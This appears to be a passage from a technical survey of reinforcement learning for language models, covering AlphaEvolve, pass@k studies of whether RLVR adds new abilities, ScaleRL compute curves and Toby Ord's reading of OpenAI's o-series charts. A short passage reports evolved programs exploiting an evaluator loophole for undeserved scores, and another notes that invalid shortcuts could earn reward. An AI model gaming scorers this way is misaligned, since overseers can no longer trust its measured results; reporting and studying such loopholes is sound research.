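The retests showed that container size also affected the yield. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in 2-millilitre tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells, probably because of differences in oxygen supply. Another mixture produced more in the wells (0.78 grams per litre, though with large variation) but less in the tubes (2.77). A physical measurement can be a poor guide if the test conditions differ from those that matter.

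### AlphaEvolve: guided search with computer programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies guided search to code. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a loop for which the user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator. In each round, the system takes an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes changes to the code. The evaluator runs the new program, and the system saves it to the database with its score. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the database ranks programs by measures such as score and diversity, and deletes some when it is full.

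Keeping the best programs lets a fixed model reach results it would almost never produce in one attempt. Suppose a solution needs five improvements, and the model has a 1% chance of finding the next one on each attempt. If the database keeps every improvement, the model needs about 500 attempts on average. If it had to make all five in a single attempt, with the same 1% chance for each, it would need about 10 billion.

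Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also wrote a search program that found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64, and Strassen's 1969 algorithm takes 49.

Like other scorers, the evaluator can have loopholes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that programs sometimes got undeserved high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. In guided search, programs that use such a loophole spread through the database, but a user can fix the evaluator and delete them. After reinforcement learning, the tendency to use the loophole would be in the model's parameters and much harder to remove.

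The same kind of evaluator can support either method. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with TTT-Discover, which adapts a model's parameters to one problem, as AlphaProof does using variants of the problem.

Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, because AlphaEvolve depends on automatic scores. A robotic laboratory like Ginkgo's can score some of those tasks automatically, but slowly. Its protein reactions were meant to run for 20 hours, while *ThetaEvolve* reports that a later version of AlphaEvolve limited each program's evaluation to 1,000 seconds.

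### Thousands of experiments and millions of attempts

| System | Number of scored items | What the scores changed |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 5.3 million attempts | the model's parameters |
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million games | the network's parameters |
| CreiLOV measurements | about 168,000 variants | reward models, if RLXF used them all |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | 29,527 mixtures | the information given to GPT-5 |
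| AlphaEvolve | thousands of programs | the program database |

At Ginkgo's pace, testing 5.3 million mixtures would take about 90 years. More robots would shorten that time but would not make each reaction faster. Reinforcement learning also benefits from many rounds. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, while GPT-5 had six rounds of experiments.

A measurement can carry more information than a pass or fail score. Suppose the true yields of different mixtures vary by 50% of their mean, and the average of four copies has an error of 8.5%. If both follow a bell curve, one result carries ½ × log₂(1 + 0.5²/0.085²) = 2.6 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for pass or fail. With the original 40% variation between copies, the average of four would carry 1.4 bits. A graded score also helps when no attempt reaches the target, as Swift's reward for progress did. But an extra bit or two per result doesn't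 make up for having 180 times fewer results.

Laboratory projects therefore have to learn more from each experiment. They usually start with a pretrained model, and many choose properties that are easy to measure in bulk, such as fluorescence. With enough data, changing the model's parameters can work well. *Aligning Protein Language Models to Stability Preferences using 1M+ Experimental Mutant Effects* describes training ESM-2 with DPO on more than a million measurements of protein stability. This let larger versions of the model keep getting better at predicting the effects of mutations, and the benefit carried over to protein families not in the training data.

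Keeping a model's parameters fixed may be better when data is scarce. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* compared methods that learned from only hundreds of measured proteins. Using a predictor to guide a fixed model's output had advantages over reinforcement learning with a protein language model. Only the predictor, which is much smaller than the protein model, had to learn from the measurements.

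### Plans to train on experiments directly

Some companies want to make experiments a regular source of reward for general AI models. Periodic Labs, founded in 2025 by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, plans to build automated laboratories and train models on the experimental results. Its first goals include finding new superconductors. When the company launched, it had no results from such training to show.

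RLXF and the Ginkgo project each tested a different part of this idea. RLXF used measurements to change a model's parameters, but people collected the training data before the model made any proposals. At Ginkgo, robots tested the model's own proposals over repeated rounds, and the results informed its next designs without changing its parameters. To train on experiments directly, a company would need a laboratory that keeps measuring the latest model's proposals, and enough results per round to tell real improvements from noise.

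## Repeated-sampling experiments: does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. This gain could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem before and after training.

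### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems in a test. Suppose a base model solves every problem 2% of the time, while a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest:

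| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 46 | 60.5% | 60% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 60% |

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. The trained model is then far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems when given 256 attempts at each.

Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually make a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a correct one:

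pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

### Base models catch up as attempts increase

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR training. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

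With one attempt, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Programming and problems with images showed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

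| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The choice of algorithm made little difference. Across six algorithms, pass@256 on new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of them scored slightly higher than the base model. So reinforcement learning does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but in this experiment the reduction grew with longer training.

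The models solved mostly the same problems before and after training. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues then measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, using perplexity (e raised to the power of the prediction loss). On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own solutions, so the base model was quite likely to write such text.

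They concluded that current RLVR makes a model more likely to produce reasoning it was already capable of, and that the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve. This fits the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, which only reweights the starting model's answers. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k, because it learned from a stronger teacher's solutions.

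### Objections to this conclusion

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The AIME sample is tiny, but the programming results agree, and programs that pass a set of tests are very hard to produce by guessing.

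Another objection is that the training was short. The run in the table above lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and pass@1 was still rising when it ended. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would eventually beat the base model. But the gap at k = 256 widened with every measurement in their run, so anyone raising this objection needs evidence that the trend reverses.

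A third objection is to using a large k. Picking the right answer out of 1,024 requires a reliable checker, which most users don't have. Also, a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so any model would solve every problem with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeed within realistic numbers of attempts. Any claim that an ability is new or old therefore holds only for a stated number of attempts.

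The perplexity test is also weaker than it looks because it averages over tokens. A base model might be nearly certain of every token in a 1,000-token solution except five, each of which it would choose 1% of the time. Those five tokens raise the perplexity by only about 2% but make the whole solution 10 billion times less likely.

### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time and used several methods to keep the model's attempts varied. Its developers argued that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling.

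In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom also developed ProRL, tested this one question at a time. For each model, they counted the questions it solved at least once before training, after training or both. They used between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test.

| Model | Solved before and after | Solved only after training | Solved only before training |
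|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these changes are luck, because a question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts may count as solved in one test and not in the next. But luck would produce about as many gains as losses between two equally able models, and every model had more losses than gains.

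Results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's success rate with one attempt was 96%, compared with 12% for its starting model, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every question. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. Prolonged training therefore made some new problems solvable, and 39 of the 48 gains were outside mathematics.

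### Many small improvements can add up to a new ability

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making existing skills more reliable can itself create new abilities. If a problem has several independent steps, the chance of solving it is the product of the chances of getting each step right. They give the example of five steps, where training raises the success rate of each from 30% to 70%. Extending it to ten steps shows why the number of attempts matters:

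| | Each step right 30% of the time | Each step right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps, pass@1 | 0.24% | 17% |
| Five steps, pass@1,024 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Ten steps, pass@1 | 0.0006% | 2.8% |
| Ten steps, pass@1,024 | 0.6% | over 99.9% |

Training did the same thing in both cases, but if we judge by 1,024 attempts, only the ten-step solution is a new ability, because the model could already solve the five-step problem before training.

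To test the idea, Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then gave them chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains correlated with the product of the success rates for the single steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual operations became less reliable during training, because the algorithm maximizes the average reward, which can mean doing worse on a few cases to do better on the rest.

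Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) went further in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by controlling everything the model had learned before reinforcement learning. They invented a language of 20 symbols in which each symbol can expand into certain strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its symbol. They first trained a small language model on random chains of single expansions and contractions, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens.

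On harder problems, contracting one string at a time takes more than 256 tokens, so solving them requires shortcuts. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model can turn "bae" directly into "a". The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so invalid shortcuts could also earn it.

On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. Early in that training, its correct solutions mostly used single contractions, but from about step 12,500 valid shortcuts were more common. Its pretraining data contained no such shortcut as a single step.

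Pretraining still mattered, because the shortcuts emerged reliably only when the pretraining data contained several contractions in a row. They did not emerge reliably when the same number of contractions was scattered through the data. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds the procedure from components the base model already has.

They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved the harder circuits even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each circuit. However, with a looser length limit, the starting models in both experiments might have solved some of these problems one step at a time, so the results are stronger evidence of new methods than of newly solvable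 problems.

### Combining skills and using a curriculum

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has never combined before. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, and in almost all cases they failed on problems that required combining two of those skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain problems only if its fine-tuning examples had included some two-part chains. Without these chains, the model did not improve, even though it could solve the individual parts. According to the paper, an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues reached the opposite result.

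Once a model has some ability to combine skills, reinforcement learning extends that ability well. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy on chains of three linked problems after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on single problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and found solutions with new structures, but some deeply nested structures remained difficult.

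These results fit the basic limitation of GRPO, which learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this limitation. They used 256 attempts per problem to find those slightly too hard for a model, fine-tuned it on a few solutions written by a teacher, and then applied reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times. Across five models, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

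Each cycle used only about 20 teacher solutions, far fewer than distillation normally needs. The result shows that a little supervised learning can make previously useless problems useful for reinforcement learning. But because the teacher solutions came from outside the model, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can extend the model's abilities.

### Chess moves that were nearly absent before training

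In chess, researchers can list every legal move and compare each move's probability before and after training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if every move of its solution was correct.

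On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favoured more likely. On hard puzzles, it also raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

Training did more than sharpen the old probabilities uniformly. Uniform sharpening would raise them all to the same power and rescale them, but in one model, the best such formula closed only 17% of the gap between the old and new probabilities.

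Repeated sampling can still easily find a move with a probability just under 5%. At 4%, for example, the move would appear at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time. The finding is therefore compatible with that of Yue and colleagues, and pass@16 did stay nearly flat for the larger models. But a puzzle that needs three such moves has a success rate of about 1 in 16,000, so raising the probability of each move can still make a practical difference.

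Pretraining loss predicted the final result closely. Shen and colleagues fitted this formula to 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. At the same C, models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher, with a rank correlation between −0.93 and −0.99. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster. Under the formula, the best split of a total computation budget puts about 20% into reinforcement learning for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million.

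The formula assumes that the score rises steadily with the logarithm of C, so it applies only before progress levels off. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same overall pattern. A separate chess study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026), found that several measurements taken after supervised fine-tuning also predicted a model's performance after reinforcement learning.

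### Borrowing 4% of the trained model's tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked which of the trained model's token choices produce its higher score. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO side by side on the same text. Their program sampled each token from the base model unless the two models' most likely next tokens differed, in which case it used the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens.

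| Method | Pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. The trained model's usual first word, "Alright", alone accounted for 35%. Zhang and colleagues also examined later replacements in successful solutions. Nearly three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 3% were opening or pausing words such as "Wait". Forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule cut its score to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on where such words occur.

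This result traces the gain to a small number of decisions, but it doesn't show that those decisions are simple. A typical solution had about 6,200 tokens, of which about 250 were borrowed from the full trained model. That model chose each one based on all the preceding text.

The combined model also solved more problems when given many attempts. At k = 256, it solved 67.5%, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. A model can therefore make the better choices that training produces without losing all the variety that training removes. Zhang and colleagues caution that their result does not prove that training created reasoning the base model could never produce.

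### Random and self-generated rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even with random rewards, while the same rewards often fail to help other model families. Wu and colleagues cite this work in questioning whether gains from RLVR reflect better reasoning. Random rewards favour right and wrong attempts equally, so according to the equation by Rad and colleagues they should not systematically change accuracy. The improvement must therefore come from a side effect of training, such as strengthening a useful habit the model already had.

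The effect of "Alright" shows that a change with no mathematical content can raise a score, and better formatting can do the same. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses because the prompt contained no examples. On the MATH500 test, 150 steps of training raised pass@1 from 34.5% to 74.4%, and part of that gain may come from learning to format answers properly. An experiment meant to show that correct rewards caused a gain should compare them with random rewards and include more than one family of models.

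A model can also generate its own reward, for example by giving a reward of 1 to each attempt whose answer matches the most common answer in its group. This adds no outside information, but it helps if the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the base model's most common answer among 16 was right for 16.7% of problems, compared with 10.0% for a single attempt. A model that always gave this answer would achieve about 70% of the gain from reinforcement learning without any answer key. Training with correct rewards also raised the accuracy of the most common answer, to 25.8%.

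### Generalization and forgetting

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate answers. Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules. The models trained with reinforcement learning performed better after the changes than those trained with SFT.

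The experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues suggests one reason. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts, using the same problems. Fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving, especially on the hardest problems. Models trained either way tried many shortcuts, but fine-tuning reinforced everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, so it suppressed steps that were more common in failures than in successes.

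Generalization from reinforcement learning has limits too. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy.

Shenfeld and colleagues reported in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning preserves a model's other abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does, for the same performance on the new task. They link forgetting to how far the model moves from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. On-policy training strengthens answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to that starting point. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model towards the given text, however unlikely the model was to produce it.

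Wu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one mathematics dataset in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a relative of GRPO. They then counted which problems each version solved within 256 attempts, compared with the starting model:

| Test | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost | Reinforcement learning: gained | Reinforcement learning: lost |
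|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| Olympiad | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the loss of performance on other tasks, while Wu and colleagues measured the loss of rare successes in the subject the model was trained on. A model can keep its general abilities and still lose unusual solutions as it concentrates on the ones that work most often. With one attempt, reinforcement learning scored 40.8% on Minerva, compared with 36.0% for supervised fine-tuning. The comparison gave supervised fine-tuning an advantage, because its worked solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

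### Which claims survive

Yue and colleagues' finding holds for ordinary RLVR on mathematics, and independent tests on other models have replicated it. Most of the gain is in reliability, and the trained model often solves fewer problems than the original when each has hundreds of attempts. However, the largest models in these experiments had about 32 billion parameters, and most of the training runs were short compared with DeepSeek's.

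The evidence contradicts the stronger claim that the base model sets a fixed limit. In the artificial language, reinforcement learning produced valid procedures that were absent from the base model's training data, and the trained model solved problems that the base model had failed 1,024 times. AlphaGo Zero learned without a pretrained base model. What a language model can learn through reinforcement learning depends on whether it sometimes solves problems slightly easier than the target, and pretraining largely determines that.

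The evidence is divided on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills without examples of combining them. It is also unclear how much of the lost variety is avoidable, although the results with borrowed tokens and curricula suggest that much of it is.

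## ScaleRL and OpenAI's o-series: what more reinforcement learning compute buys

Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger pretraining run will lower a model's loss. Reinforcement learning on language models long lacked a comparable method, so a team often had to complete the full run to find out whether a recipe would keep improving the model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tried to provide one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), using experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They also recommend a training recipe called ScaleRL.

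### A curve with a ceiling

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the problems. Every 100 training steps, they had the model make 16 attempts at each of these and recorded the share that were right. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

score = start + (A − start) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

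C is the compute spent so far. A is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. C_mid and B describe efficiency, meaning how soon the model gets close to the ceiling. Here are three invented methods that all start at 20%:

| GPU-hours | A = 60%, C_mid = 2,000, B = 1 | A = 60%, C_mid = 2,000, B = 2 | A = 70%, C_mid = 4,000, B = 2 |
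|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 28.0% | 22.9% |
| 2,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| 4,000 | 46.7% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| 20,000 | 56.4% | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| 200,000 | 59.6% | 60.0% | 70.0% |

A team that compared scores at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the second method, although the third is far better for a long run. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this, and they recommend comparing fitted ceilings instead of early scores. Their fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the results less stable.

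### What moves the ceiling and what saves compute

They first changed one part of a GRPO-like method at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise (32-bit) arithmetic in the model's last layer | ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO's update rule | much higher ceiling |
| Dropping problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time | higher ceiling |
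| More problems in each batch | slower start, higher ceiling |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | much higher ceiling |
| Generating attempts continuously, so that chips spend less time idle | similar ceiling, reached with less compute |
| More attempts per problem, with fewer problems per batch | almost none |

More precise arithmetic reduces the numerical mismatch between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them. When a token's probability ratio passes the limit, the DAPO and GRPO update rules stop learning from that token, while CISPO keeps it in the update and caps its weight. The larger model, a version of Llama 4, outperformed the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

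Khatri and colleagues then combined the best options into ScaleRL and undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of these variants had similar ceilings and differed mainly in efficiency. Going back to DAPO's rule, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. A change that raises the ceiling of a weak method may therefore add little to a good one. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL put the ceiling's margin of error at about 2 percentage points, so smaller differences between methods may be chance.

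The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. A forecast for the larger model, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, was also accurate. The longest run took about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's training, but on newer chips.

These forecasts cover only a doubling or tripling of compute, and a curve already near its ceiling is easy to extend. For example, with the second of the three invented methods above, the score changes by less than half a point between 20,000 and 200,000 GPU-hours. Forecasting is most useful for rejecting poor recipes early, with a fraction of the compute of a full run.

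### Why pretraining follows a different law

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, uses the standard formula for pretraining:

loss = E + a × C^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. If α were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the rest of the loss by 11%. Progress is slow, but it continues at the same rate over many such increases.

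The ScaleRL curve also becomes a power law well past its midpoint, where the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^(−B). With B = 2, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 99% of that distance, so most of the gain comes within a fairly narrow range of compute.

Much of this contrast arises because the formulas describe different things. The pretraining law covers separate models, which are larger and trained on more text as compute grows. The ScaleRL curve follows a single model as it practises on a fixed set of problems, and it levels off once the model has learned most of what it can from them. The ceiling depends on the model, the problems, the permitted length of an attempt and the algorithm. Khatri and colleagues raised it by changing three of these. A different set of problems would have its own curve, so a plateau on one set is weak evidence of how far the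 model could improve on others.

The curve can also overstate a model's progress. When Khatri and colleagues used small batches, scores on the reserved problems kept rising after scores on outside tests had stopped improving.

Some developers report that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, which produces a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve. Microsoft AI describes such gains over many thousands of steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the same pattern for both pass@1 and pass@16 on training problems, and steady improvement on new ones. Because a percentage can't rise above 100, these lines are probably the middle parts of S-shaped curves.

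Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the straight-line and S-shaped formulas. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The formulas were almost indistinguishable over those first steps, so a good early fit may not show whether a ceiling is near. After step 200, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts for programming and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

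### What OpenAI said about o3

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it reported that the model's AIME scores rose with both training compute and the time the model spent thinking before it answered. When it introduced o3, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had increased both by "an additional order of magnitude" and still saw clear gains, which it compared with the trend in pretraining its GPT models. It also reported that o3 did better than o1 at the same cost and response time, so the improvement did not come only from longer thinking.

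The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base model. If so, 18 months of progress at OpenAI came from training after pretraining. More compute may not explain all of that progress, because the company could also have improved its algorithms and practice problems.

### Ord's reading of the charts

Late in 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used OpenAI's charts to argue that reinforcement learning turns compute into ability very inefficiently. His argument has five steps:

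1. In the o1 chart, 100 times more thinking raises the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raises it from about 33% to 66%, so the second line is roughly half as steep.
2. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more compute.
3. A chart from the launch of o3 shows a similar slope. From the start of o1's training to the end of o3's, compute grew 10,000-fold and the score rose from about 26% to 88%.
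4. If the rule is right, ten times more reinforcement learning should be worth about √10, or 3.2, times more thinking. On another chart, o3 does match o1 with about a third of the tokens.
5. The early increases were affordable only because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the total.

The last step is simple arithmetic. The table shows what a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning does to the compute for both stages together:

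| Reinforcement learning before the increase, relative to pretraining | Total training compute afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times as much |

Ord expected that reinforcement learning compute could feasibly grow another 10 or 100 times beyond GPT-5, but that cheap growth would end there. He also estimated how much more would be needed to match the gains from the 100-fold increases in pretraining compute that separated GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Earlier studies had suggested that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. By Ord's rule, that equals 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, which no company could afford.

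### Thinking longer at answer time

Ord attributes most of the improvement in reasoning models to longer thinking. He compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he treats as its likely base. At the same answer length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of the gain came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

More training and more thinking both improve the model, but a company pays for training once and for thinking every time someone uses the model. Having more users spreads the cost of training over more answers, but tripling the thinking still triples the cost of generating each one.

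They are also hard to separate, because reinforcement learning makes long thinking useful. Giving a base model 100 times more tokens would not turn it into o3. Training can raise the level at which further thinking stops helping, and Ord's exchange rate between training and thinking does not account for this.

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of method. With the first, a model benefits from more thinking only up to the largest amount it used on a task in training. With the second, it continues to benefit well beyond that amount. Tillman considers the second kind a more recent development that laboratories are still learning to use. It weakens the link between the compute used in training and the compute used when the model is run, since a developer can train on shorter attempts and still gain from longer ones later.

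### How well Ord's argument holds up

The figure of 10,000 depends heavily on how one reads the charts. A rise from 33% to 66% over a 100-fold increase in compute implies a factor of about 4,300 to go from 20% to 80%, and the o3 chart implies about 7,400. If the first rise were 28 points instead of 33, the factor would be about 19,000. Both charts show AIME scores for models from one company. Ord also finds that GPT-5 matches o3 on two other tests with about a third of the tokens, but OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute, so this can't confirm the rule.

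The estimate of 1,000,000 is much weaker because it multiplies two uncertain exchange rates, one of which is based partly on results from board games. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases in compute as thinking does, instead of twice as many, the estimate would be about 30,000.

Ord connects the poor scaling to how little information each score carries. But a constant disadvantage would shift the line on the chart without making it flatter. Longer attempts are a better explanation. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, total tokens grow with the square of the step count. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope.

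Developers can limit this growth. Microsoft AI capped attempts at 8,000 tokens early in training and raised the cap in stages to 128,000. Meta subtracted a penalty for thinking time from Muse Spark's reward. On some tests, including AIME, Muse Spark first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again.

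Better methods can also change the slope. On a ScaleRL curve, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute, or 4 times when B is 2. Ord's factor of 10,000 would correspond to a B of 0.3. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because ScaleRL's gain ends at the ceiling for one set of problems, while OpenAI has not described the training behind its charts. A developer who keeps adding harder problems might get a series of steep curves with rising ceilings, and a line through all of them would be much flatter than any single curve. The slope of that line would depend on both compute and how quickly people can supply new tasks.

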